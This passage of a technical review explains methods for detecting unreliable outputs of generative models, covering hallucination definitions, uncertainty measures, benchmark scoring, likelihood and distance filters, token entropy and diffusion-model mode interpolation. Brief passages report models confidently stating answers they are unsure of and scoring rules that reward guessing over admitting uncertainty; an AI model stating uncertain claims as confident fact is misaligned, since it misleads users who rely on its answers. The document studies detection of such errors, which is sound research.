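# Detecting unreliable outputs of generative models by distributional filters, uncertainty estimates and ensembles

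## What counts as an unreliable output, and how a detector is scored

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples and produces new items of the same kind, such as text, images, molecular structures or weather forecasts. Its outputs can look plausible but be wrong. Checking each one against the truth is slow, and often impossible because the truth isn't known. Researchers have therefore built detectors that use other signs to estimate which outputs are unreliable. Some detectors measure how improbable an output is, given the model's training data. Some compare repeated outputs, or the outputs of several models, and treat disagreement as a warning. Others are classifiers trained on labelled errors.

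Two cases show the kind of error at issue. The data scientist Teresa Kubacka made up the phrase "cycloidal inverted electromagnon" and asked an early version of ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT gave a plausible explanation, with citations so convincing that she checked whether she had typed the name of a real phenomenon. In the second case, OpenAI's video generator Sora produced a video of the Glenfinnan Viaduct in Scotland that shows two railway tracks, though the real viaduct has one, and a steam locomotive with an extra chimney.

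Both outputs follow the pattern of their kind. Physics papers discuss things with names like that and cite sources, and many viaducts carry two tracks. The invented part looks no different from the rest, so a viewer who has never seen Glenfinnan has no reason to question the second track.

The usual word for such an error is *hallucination*, meaning a generated output that looks plausible but is false or misrepresents what it is taken to describe. The second condition is needed for images. A picture of a two-track viaduct, for example, is wrong only if it is taken to show the Glenfinnan Viaduct, which has one track. Critics of the term include the computer scientist Mary Shaw, who objects that it treats software as a person and makes plain errors sound like quirks.

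A *confabulation* is an arbitrary hallucination, so asking the model again tends to give a different answer. For example, a model is confabulating if it gives five different dates when asked five times for an obscure chemist's birthday. If it gives the same popular misconception every time, it is hallucinating but not confabulating, and asking again will not expose the error.

### False, unsupported, or unusual

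An output can be false, unsupported by a given source, or unlike the training data. Any of these properties can occur without the others, though people often conflate them.

Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination contradicts the facts or invents something that does not exist. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, a document in the prompt, or the model's own earlier reasoning. For example, if a model summarises a contract and adds the correct name of the local court, which the contract never mentions, that detail is true but unfaithful to the contract.

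An output can also have a source and still be false. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recounts how Google's AI Overview, the generated summary shown with search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

A citation can fail because the source does not exist or because it does not support the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test from early 2026 by researchers in Switzerland and Germany that checks for each failure separately. The researchers put 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming to language models, and a second model added two follow-up questions to each. On research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7% and its rate of claims that the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%.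 A checker that only confirmed that each reference existed would have missed most of the remaining errors.

Whether an output is unlike the training data is a separate question from whether it is wrong. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which a model's training examples are assumed to be drawn, and an output is *out-of-distribution* if it is unlike what that distribution produces. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but text like it is ordinary because the mistake is common. A chest scan of a person whose organs are mirrored left to right can be accurate even though it is very unusual. A *distributional filter*, a rule that rejects inputs or outputs judged too improbable under the training distribution or too far from it, would tend to pass the sentence and reject the scan. Such a filter can be useful only where unusual outputs are more likely to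 be wrong than ordinary ones, which has to be checked case by case.

*Extrapolation* is prediction or generation beyond the training data. The term can be used loosely, but in its strict, geometric sense it means landing outside the convex hull of the training points, which is the region made up of all their weighted averages.

### How the models produce an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program draws one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end.

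The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If the model assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 to the tokens of a three-token answer, the answer's probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36.

This procedure makes detection harder in some ways. Long answers have low probabilities simply because they are long. The probability of one meaning is also split among many token sequences, such as "Paris" and "It is Paris". And as Kang and colleagues point out, a language model gives a new distribution to inspect at every step, whereas a classifier with a fixed list of labels gives only one. The random draw is useful, though, because running the same prompt twice can produce two different answers, which anyone can compare. The network also computes many intermediate numbers, its *activations*, at each step. Researchers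 can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to recognise errors from these activations.

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from the whole picture at once. During training, the program takes a real image *x*₀ and mixes it with random noise *ε* to get

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*,

where *a*ₜ runs from nearly 1 (almost all image) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). The network sees the mixture and learns to estimate the noise in it. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, lets the network estimate the noise, removes a part of it, and repeats, often for dozens of steps or more. A text prompt can steer each estimate.

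Up to a scale factor, subtracting the estimated noise moves the picture in the direction in which probability under the (noisy) training distribution rises most steeply. Each step therefore pushes the picture towards resembling the training images. Each step also yields a guess at the finished picture, because the equation above can be solved for *x*₀ given *x*ₜ and an estimate of *ε*. An observer can track whether and how that guess settles. A diffusion model does not directly give the probability of the finished picture, which requires an extra calculation that often takes a lot of computation. The same procedure works on atom coordinates or weather maps in place of pixels.

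Neither procedure checks the output against the world. Developers can attach a search tool, which puts documents into the prompt, but the model still generates its answer in the same way.

### Probability, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

*Density* is how much probability a distribution places around a given point. For adult heights, it is high near 1.70 metres and very low near 2.20 metres. *Support* is the region where a distribution gives outputs a probability above zero, or above a negligible level. The support of a die roll is the numbers one to six, so seven is outside it.

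*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, their entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has zero. When applied to a language model's answers, this formula treats two wordings of the same answer as different outcomes. *Semantic entropy* fixes this by first grouping answers that have the same meaning.

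High entropy can have different causes. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from the question or the process itself. For example, "Name a city in France" has many right answers, and more training will not reduce them to one. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Kang and colleagues give the example of a model trained mainly on English and then used in a language with few written resources, where more text in that language would help. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that matters for catching hallucinations, and researchers put considerable effort into separating it from aleatoric uncertainty.

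A standard way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to average the predictions of several models that fit the training data about equally well. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of the models' separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, called the mutual information, is the epistemic part.

Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question. If each gives "yes" a probability of 50%, the average is 50% and the total uncertainty is one bit. All of it is aleatoric, because each model alone also has one bit of entropy. If one model gives "yes" 100% and the other gives it 0%, the average and the total are the same, but each model alone has zero entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic. This is the reasoning behind measuring agreement in an *ensemble*, which is a set of several models or several samples from one model.

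If both models give "yes" a probability of 100% when the answer is "no", the calculation returns zero uncertainty of either kind. Kang and colleagues also describe a definition that would catch this case, in which epistemic uncertainty is the model's expected error minus the error that would remain even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. That difference is as large as it can be here, but computing it requires the true distribution. Practical methods instead measure disagreement between models, which indicates epistemic uncertainty only when models that lack the relevant knowledge make different errors.

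*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the stated answer is right. A forecaster is calibrated at the 70% level if it rains on 70% of the days for which they announced a 70% chance of rain. Language models can be poorly calibrated. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about in a surprising number of cases.

### How often current models get facts wrong

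Part of the problem is how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help the score. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, presents OpenAI's September 2025 argument that models hallucinate because standard training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

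*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scoring rule for its 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and an abstention counts zero, with the resulting index running from −100 to 100. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so answering is better than abstaining only when *p* is above one half.

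In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with 44 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Its score and accuracy imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered.

The same leaderboard carries a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis calculates by dividing the wrong answers by all responses that were not correct. For Fable 5.1 it is roughly 73%. Readers easily mistake this rate for the share of answers that are wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 53% accuracy in November 2025 with a hallucination rate of 88%, so it answered about 41% of all questions wrongly. The lowest rate on the September 2026 leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B,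 a very small model. A model can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question it cannot answer, even if it can answer very few.

Test conditions also affect scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the same network as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, gives a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the index's scale. Anthropic used only the public part of the question set, without web search, while Artificial Analysis tested a version that hands some requests to another model. The 14-point gap is therefore poor evidence of any difference in knowledge. A comparison within Anthropic's own test is more informative. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was nearly the same.

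Hallucination rates can be much lower outside closed-book quizzes. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra. The hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI warns that error rates are far higher in these conversations than in ordinary use, so if the 4.2% comes from that test, everyday answers contain even fewer errors. However, two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

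### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each output a risk score and flag outputs that score above a threshold the user chooses. Researchers test a detector on outputs already marked right or wrong, measuring its *sensitivity*, the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of right outputs it does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, so a single pair of figures describes the detector at only one threshold.

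To compare detectors, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and take the area under the curve, the AUROC. This is the probability that the detector scores a random wrong output as riskier than a random right one, with 0.5 as chance. Say two wrong answers have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

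AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks outputs, so it does not measure calibration. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 20% of days, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC can overstate a detector's ability if the test mixes easy and hard topics. A detector that rates every legal answer as risky will score well if legal answers are often wrong, even if it cannot tell a right legal answer from a wrong one.

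*Selective answering* is closer to how people use a detector. The user withholds the outputs the detector rates as riskiest and measures accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and 12 of the 20 riskiest answers are wrong. If the user withholds those 20, 72 of the remaining 80 are right. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the user loses eight correct answers. Withholding 20 answers at random would, on average, leave accuracy at 80%.

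None of these measures settles how far a user should trust a flag, because that also depends on how common errors are. If a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 1,000 answers from a model that gets 50 of them wrong, it should flag about 140 answers, of which 45 (32%) are actually wrong. If the model gets 400 wrong, the detector should flag about 420, of which 360 (86%) are actually wrong. These error rates of 5% and 40% are close to the lowest and highest measured rates above, about 4% and about 41%.

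| | 50 of 1,000 wrong | 400 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 45 | 360 |
| Right answers flagged | 95 | 60 |
| All flags | 140 | 420 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 32% | 86% |
| Wrong answers missed | 5 | 40 |

With the better model, about two in three flags are false alarms, because the detector flags 95 of the 950 right answers (10%) and 45 of the 50 wrong ones (90%). The detector has not changed, and its AUROC can be identical in both columns. A detector that works well on one model can therefore give mostly false alarms on a newer one, only because the newer model makes fewer errors. For 86% of flags to be correct again at the lower error rate, with sensitivity still at 90%, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.2%.

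## Judging an output by its probability

For the simplest distributional filter, a developer trains a model on examples like those the generator learned from, so that it can assign a density to any possible item. The filter then rejects every item whose density falls below a threshold, such as the density that 99% of held-out examples exceed. Christopher Bishop proposed this kind of filter for neural networks in 1994. The reasoning is that a network has little basis for its answer where it saw few examples. The developer needs no labelled errors and does not have to guess what the strange items will look like.

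Researchers call the density that a trained model assigns to an item its *likelihood*. By 2018, several kinds of neural network could compute or approximate it for images. PixelCNN predicts an image one pixel value at a time, as a language model predicts tokens, and multiplies the probabilities. Glow uses a reversible calculation to turn each image into a point in a space where the training images should follow a simple bell-shaped distribution. It computes the density there and corrects for how much the calculation stretches or squeezes space. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, which gives an approximate likelihood. (Filters for diffusion models can instead use how much the intermediate guesses vary.)

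### The house-number experiment

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested whether such models could detect unfamiliar images. They trained all three kinds on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks, and computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Every image in both collections is a list of 3,072 numbers, with three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. For likelihood to work as a filter, the models would have to assign lower likelihoods to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images.

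The results for Glow are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂(density) divided by 3,072, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The average was 3.386 for the training photographs, 3.464 for CIFAR-10 photographs that the model had not seen, and 2.389 for the house numbers. The last two averages differ by 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. A typical house number therefore had about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical unseen photograph. A filter that rejects low densities would discard the photographs and keep the house numbers.

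PixelCNN and the VAE had the same problem, and so did Glow on other pairs of collections. A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey pictures of clothes, gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothes. The effect was not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher likelihood. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged.

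The researchers first suspected Glow's correction for stretching, because that term seemed to produce the house numbers' advantage. They retrained Glow with the same correction for every image, but the house numbers still came out ahead. They attribute this to the house numbers' lower variance. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the variance around those averages is 11% to 21% lower for the house numbers, depending on the colour channel. For the retrained Glow, an approximate calculation shows that a collection with the same average and a smaller variance gets a higher likelihood whatever weights the network learns. The explanation also predicts that fading an image towards mid-grey should raise its likelihood, and in their test it did.

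Samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers, however. The model gives its highest densities to images that it practically never generates.

### Why the densest point is never sampled

A simpler distribution has the same property. Draw 1,000 independent numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Together they give the position of a point *x* in 1,000-dimensional space, and the density of this distribution, a standard Gaussian, is

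*p*(*x*) = (2π)⁻⁵⁰⁰ · exp(−‖*x*‖²/2),

where ‖*x*‖ is the distance from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, where all 1,000 numbers are zero, and falls with distance in every direction.

A sample's squared distance from the origin is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The distance itself is therefore close to √1000, or about 31.6. Nearly every sample lies in a thin shell between 29.5 and 33.7 units from the origin, and practically none lie near the centre.

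Samples almost never land near the centre because the probability of landing in a region depends on its volume as well as its density. The density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, times the density at a distance of 31.6. But a ball of half that radius has only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, times the volume of a ball of radius 31.6. The higher density doesn't make up for the smaller volume, so the chance that a sample lands in the inner ball is below 10⁻⁸³.

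Suppose a second data set has the same centre but a variance of 0.8 instead of 1. Its points lie about 28.3 units out, just inside the shell, and the first distribution gives them about e¹⁰⁰ times the density of its own samples. A filter that checks only for low density would therefore rate them above those samples. The house numbers relate to CIFAR-10 in a similar way.

### Testing for typicality

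If normal items have a characteristic density, a filter can reject items whose density is too high or too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) built such a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. It averages −log *p*(*x*) over a batch of items and measures the gap between that average and the training set's. They set the threshold at the gap that 99% of random batches from held-out data stayed under. In the Gaussian example, the gap for a single point is ½|1000 − ‖*x*‖²|. This is 500 at the origin and around 20 for a typical sample, so the test rejects the origin.

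With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and 100% of batches of ten, but only about 1% of batches of real CIFAR-10 photographs. The need for batches seriously limits the test's use on generated outputs, since a user who asks for one picture has only one to test.

Larger batches do not always help. PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST gave almost the same spread of likelihoods to NotMNIST, a collection of letters in various typefaces, as to Fashion-MNIST, and the test detected only 1% of NotMNIST batches even with 25 images in each. The same problem occurred when Glow was trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs. No likelihood threshold, one-sided or two-sided, can separate two collections whose likelihoods match.

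### Penalising disagreement between density models

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, tried a different repair. They trained five density models from different random starting points and scored each image by

WAIC(*x*) = mean of log *p*(*x*) − variance of log *p*(*x*),

with the mean and variance taken over the five models. The name stands for the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, a statistical measure that this formula adapts. A low score marks an image as suspicious. An image that all five models rate highly keeps its score, while an image on which they disagree loses points. This is one use of an ensemble of models, and it differs from the plain averaging that failed in the house-number experiment because it subtracts the variance.

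WAIC computed from five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.075 for a single model's likelihood. The researchers had not expected this, because they had shown on a Gaussian example that WAIC, like density, is highest at the centre, where almost no samples lie, so it should not recognise atypical points. They tentatively suggested that the likelihoods of unfamiliar images depend heavily on chance differences in training, which would make WAIC's variance term large.

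Others did not get the same result. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) computed WAIC with their own five Glow models and found that the house numbers scored as high as the photographs or higher. They tried to account for two known differences in training, the optimiser and the stopping rule, but neither mattered. A third group got an AUROC of 0.146 with PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. In the original experiments, WAIC was also no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 photographs flipped upside down, with an AUROC of 0.504, while a detector based on an image classifier reached 0.842. WAIC may work for some sets of models, but users can't know in advance whether it will work for theirs.

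### Comparing with a background model

The third group, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), proposed its own fix in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They noticed that most of an image's likelihood can come from parts unrelated to its subject. Among small greyscale images, for example, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black background pixels. Handwritten digits have more black around them than clothes do, which helps explain the digits' high likelihoods.

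Their remedy uses a second model that learns the background and little else. They copied the training data, replaced a random share of the values in each item (often 10% to 30%), and trained the second model on these damaged copies. The damage destroys shapes such as sleeves and collars but preserves general features such as large dark areas. The score is

log *p*(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*),

where *p* is the ordinary model and *p*₀ the background model. If both models rate the background about equally, its contribution cancels, and what remains depends on the subject.

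The team also tested the method on DNA. They trained a model on short sequences from ten groups of bacteria known before 2011 and used it to flag sequences from groups discovered after 2016. The distracting feature was the share of the letters G and C, which strongly affects a sequence's likelihood. The table shows the AUROCs from Ren and colleagues (2019) for all three tasks, including their test of WAIC.

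| Training data | Items to flag | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 | 0.146 |
| Pictures of clothes | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 | 0.221 |
| DNA of known bacteria | DNA of new bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 | 0.628 |

The ratio improves results greatly on images but only modestly on DNA, where it still ranks about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. The DNA task is closer to real use because the new bacteria are related to the known ones and weren't chosen to look different.

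The background model also needs tuning. In a trial with images of clothes as the training data and NotMNIST letters as the items to flag, the AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.80 depending on how much the researchers corrupted the data and how strongly they restricted the network's weights. They chose the best settings using one unfamiliar dataset and tested them on another. A developer who has no unfamiliar examples must simulate some. When the researchers did this for the clothes and digits, the AUROC was still 0.958.

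### Would a perfect density model help?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that these failures need not come from imperfect models and so may not disappear as models improve. Their argument starts from the fact that density depends on how one chooses to describe an item.

Suppose a machine makes cubes with sides from 1 to 3 cm, with every length equally likely. If we describe each cube by its side, all cubes have the same probability density, ½ per centimetre. If we describe it by its volume, a cube with side *s* has density 1/(6*s*²) per cubic centimetre, because the same small change in side changes the volume of a large cube more than that of a small one. This density is 1/6 for the smallest cube and 1/54 for the largest. The largest cubes now look nine times less normal than the smallest, although the cubes are the same and both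 descriptions contain the same information.

If a reversible function *f* changes the description, the new density is the old one divided by the factor by which *f* stretches space at that point. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, *f* can be chosen to give every item any density. It can make all densities equal, in which case a low-density filter cannot separate any items from the rest and a typicality test accepts everything. In two or more dimensions, *f* can also swap the densities of a normal item and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution.

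Le Lan and Dinh therefore propose that, with unlimited data, a sound detector should flag the same inputs under every reversible description of them. Density filters and typicality tests both fail this requirement. The failure matters even if nobody picks a description to fool a filter, they argue, because pixel values are already an arbitrary description, shaped by camera sensors and image processing. Their example in ordinary pixel values is an image with a few white pixels among a great many nearly black ones. The black pixels are about 1,000 times as common but cover 1,000 times as large a range of colours, so black and white have equal density. A density filter with a perfect model passes the white pixels and flags a particular dark grey.

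The argument depends on the assumption that the true distribution gives every possible item a density above zero. If house numbers lie entirely outside the support of CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give them zero density under any description, and the house-number result would be a modelling error. Le Lan and Dinh discuss this view, which appears in a paper from the same period, and reply that adding even slight random noise to the photographs puts every image inside the support. Their result therefore leaves open whether better models would have detected the house numbers, but it rules out a general guarantee that a low density marks an anomaly.

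The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because changing the description of the data multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But the ratio requires a background distribution, and choosing one amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. Part of the original appeal of the density filter was that it didn't require such a guess.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) proposes an explanation for why the items with misleadingly high density tend to be simple. It uses an item's *local intrinsic dimension*, which is roughly the number of independent ways the item can change slightly and still be plausible. A street scene, for example, has a higher intrinsic dimension than a flat grey wall. A model can place very high density on a region around the simple images that is so thin that its total probability is negligible, so the model never generates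 anything from it. The proposed filter uses two thresholds to reject items with low likelihood and items with high likelihood but low intrinsic dimension. It clearly outperformed likelihood alone. Different methods of estimating the dimension give very different values for the same images, but the filter probably needs only the ranking of images by dimension.

### When to withhold a summary or a translation

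All these image experiments test whether a filter recognises images from a different collection, not whether it catches bad outputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) addresses the second problem for text. It examines when a model that summarises articles and another that translates from English into French should each withhold their output.

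The obvious score is *perplexity*, which adjusts the probability of a text for its length. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the tokens. For a three-token answer with a probability of 0.36, the perplexity is 0.36^(−1/3), or about 1.41. A model that always gave two tokens a probability of 1/2 each would have a perplexity of 2.

The summariser was trained on BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Its outputs had *lower* perplexity on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* than on BBC articles. Perplexity detected the unfamiliar articles with an AUROC of 0.424, worse than chance. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this can be useless as a summary even when every token has a high probability.

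Ren and colleagues (2022) replaced probability with distance. As the network reads the input and writes the output, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Averaging these lists over a text gives a single point, the text's *embedding*. The researchers fitted a Gaussian with mean *μ* and covariance matrix Σ to the embeddings of 10,000 training examples, and measured how far a new embedding *z* was from it by the Mahalanobis distance,

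MD(*z*) = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*).

This is a squared distance that counts a deviation for more in directions where the training examples vary little. They then fitted a second Gaussian to embeddings from general web text and subtracted the distance to that one:

RMD(*z*) = MD(*z*) − MD₀(*z*).

The result is the *relative Mahalanobis distance*. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the training data, and mean 4 and standard deviation 2 for web text. A text with embedding 1 scores 1² − (3/2)² = −1.25, which marks it as familiar. A text with embedding 3 scores 3² − (1/2)² = 8.75, which marks it as foreign. Up to a constant and a factor of −2, the score is the log-likelihood ratio of the two Gaussians, with web text as the background.

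The relative distance of the output reached an AUROC of 0.958 for the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, compared with 0.944 for the plain Mahalanobis distance. It reached 0.998 for transcripts of casual chats. Calculating it adds almost no compute to running the model.

Legal texts were an exception for the translation model. They came from outside its training data, but the relative distance of the input gave an AUROC of only 0.389, and none of the other scores did much better than chance. The legal texts shared many words with the training data. They were also among the texts the model translated best, so withholding them would have been a mistake.

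To test how well the scores predict quality, the team asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four collections on a scale from 1 to 5. The team compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. They combined perplexity and relative distance by adding each summary's percentile ranks on the two. They also tested a separate language model that checks whether a summary follows from its article.

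| Score | BBC articles only | All four collections |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and relative distance | 0.250 | 0.415 |
| Separate checking model | 0.337 | 0.381 |

On familiar articles, relative distance barely predicts quality, and combining it with perplexity is no better than using perplexity alone. It helps distinguish familiar from unfamiliar material, which perplexity does badly. On chat transcripts alone, the correlation between perplexity and quality fell to 0.068. The researchers connect perplexity with aleatoric uncertainty and distance with epistemic uncertainty, which fits these different uses.

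The combination also worked best for selective answering, leaving the highest average quality at almost every share of withheld summaries. It removed summaries of chats and Reddit stories first, and kept nearly all the news summaries until the user withheld about 30% of the total. For translation, the combination raised the correlation with an automatic quality measure from 0.286 to 0.361. Distance alone was worse than perplexity unless the user withheld more than about 65% of the translations.

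A single Gaussian can fit a text generator's embeddings poorly, because *Rainproof* (2022) shows that they can form several separate clusters. The centre of a Gaussian fitted to two clusters can lie in the gap between them, so a text that resembles neither cluster may get the best score. Classifiers can avoid this by fitting one Gaussian per label, but a text generator has no labels to divide its training data.

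### Uncertainty at each token

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer, so one uncertain token, such as a date, can have little effect on it if the model is confident about the rest. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at every step and examine how these entropies are distributed over the answer.

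Their detector first collects token entropies from a set of reference answers, ideally ones already judged correct. Let *F*(*h*) be the share of those entropies that are no larger than *h*. The *calibrated entropy score* of a new answer is

CES = √(*F*(mean entropy) · *F*(maximum entropy)).

Suppose an answer's mean entropy is higher than 60% of the reference entropies and its maximum is higher than 95%. Its score is √(0.60 × 0.95), or about 0.75. A second answer with the same mean but a maximum higher than only 80% scores about 0.69, so the first answer is more suspicious.

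The team tested ten language models on eight sets of questions, collecting 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations and using another language model to judge whether they were correct. In 72 combinations, the token entropies of hallucinated and correct answers had significantly different distributions, but with so many tokens even a slight difference is statistically significant. The differences were small, with the two cumulative curves at most 10 percentage points apart in the median case.

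Villani and colleagues also report that a significant difference remained in all 80 combinations after they removed the difference in means, and conclude that the shape of the distribution is itself informative. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because subtracting the means can create a difference in shape that a detector could not use. Entropy cannot fall below zero, and many tokens are nearly certain, so both groups have a cluster of values close to zero. Subtracting a different mean from each group moves the two clusters apart.

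The new score did little better than perplexity in the published results for two of the models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. It had the higher AUROC in ten of 16 comparisons, but the differences ranged from −0.013 to +0.021 and averaged less than 0.005, well within the statistical error of a single comparison. The score's AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.79. The study used the same 500 answers to build the reference and to test the detector, so these figures do not show how the detector performs on new answers.

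The method's main advantage is that it needs only one run of the model, while many rival detectors need five or more answers to the same question. Across all 80 combinations, its average rank among 17 methods was 6.29, close to the best average of 6.16, and it did not differ significantly from the leading multi-answer methods. A version that used all 500 answers as the reference, without any labels, did about as well as the labelled one. Token entropy is therefore a reasonable first check when a model's provider discloses token probabilities, which some do not.

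The score becomes less reliable for answers shorter than about ten tokens, which include many names and dates. It also fails on confident errors, such as popular misconceptions, because their token entropies can match those of correct answers.

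## Filtering invented images in diffusion models

At each denoising step, a diffusion model predicts the finished image anew. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) built a filter that measures how much these predictions change. They also proposed mode interpolation as a cause of errors such as six-fingered hands.

They define a hallucination as a generated item *x* for which the real data density *q*(*x*) is less than *ε*, where *ε* is zero or vanishingly small. Because the definition uses the real distribution and not a model's estimate of it, nobody can apply it directly to photographs. They therefore began with data they had made themselves, for which they knew *q*.

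One of their datasets consists of small black-and-white images with three columns. The first column contains a triangle half the time, the second a square and the third a pentagon, so no image has two shapes of the same type. A diffusion model trained on 5,000 of these images still repeated a shape in about 5% of the images it generated.

### How a smooth score fills the gaps

The *score* of a distribution at a point is the gradient of its log density, ∇ log *p*(*x*). It is the uphill direction that each denoising step follows, and its length gives the steepness. The network's noise estimate *ε̂* yields an estimate of it:

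*s*(*x*ₜ) = −*ε̂* / √(1 − *a*ₜ).

The simplest experiment used single numbers in place of images. The numbers came from three narrow bell curves with means of 1, 2 and 3 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each peak is called a *mode*, and there is practically no data between modes. At 1.5, ten standard deviations from the two nearest means, the density is about 4 × 10⁻²² of its peak value.

The true score is close to (1 − *x*)/0.05² on the left of that midpoint and (2 − *x*)/0.05² on the right, and it switches abruptly near the midpoint. It changes from about −189 at *x* = 1.49, a strong push to the left, to about +189 at *x* = 1.51, an equally strong push to the right. A sample that follows the true score therefore leaves the gap quickly.

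A neural network's output tends to change gradually with its input, and training provides almost no examples in the gap at low noise. The network therefore learns a smoother curve, which is too weak around the midpoint. A sample still near the midpoint late in the process can run out of steps before it reaches a mode. Aithal and colleagues call this *mode interpolation*, in which the model generates a point *θx* + (1 − *θ*)*y* between two plausible items *x* and *y*, where *q* is negligible.

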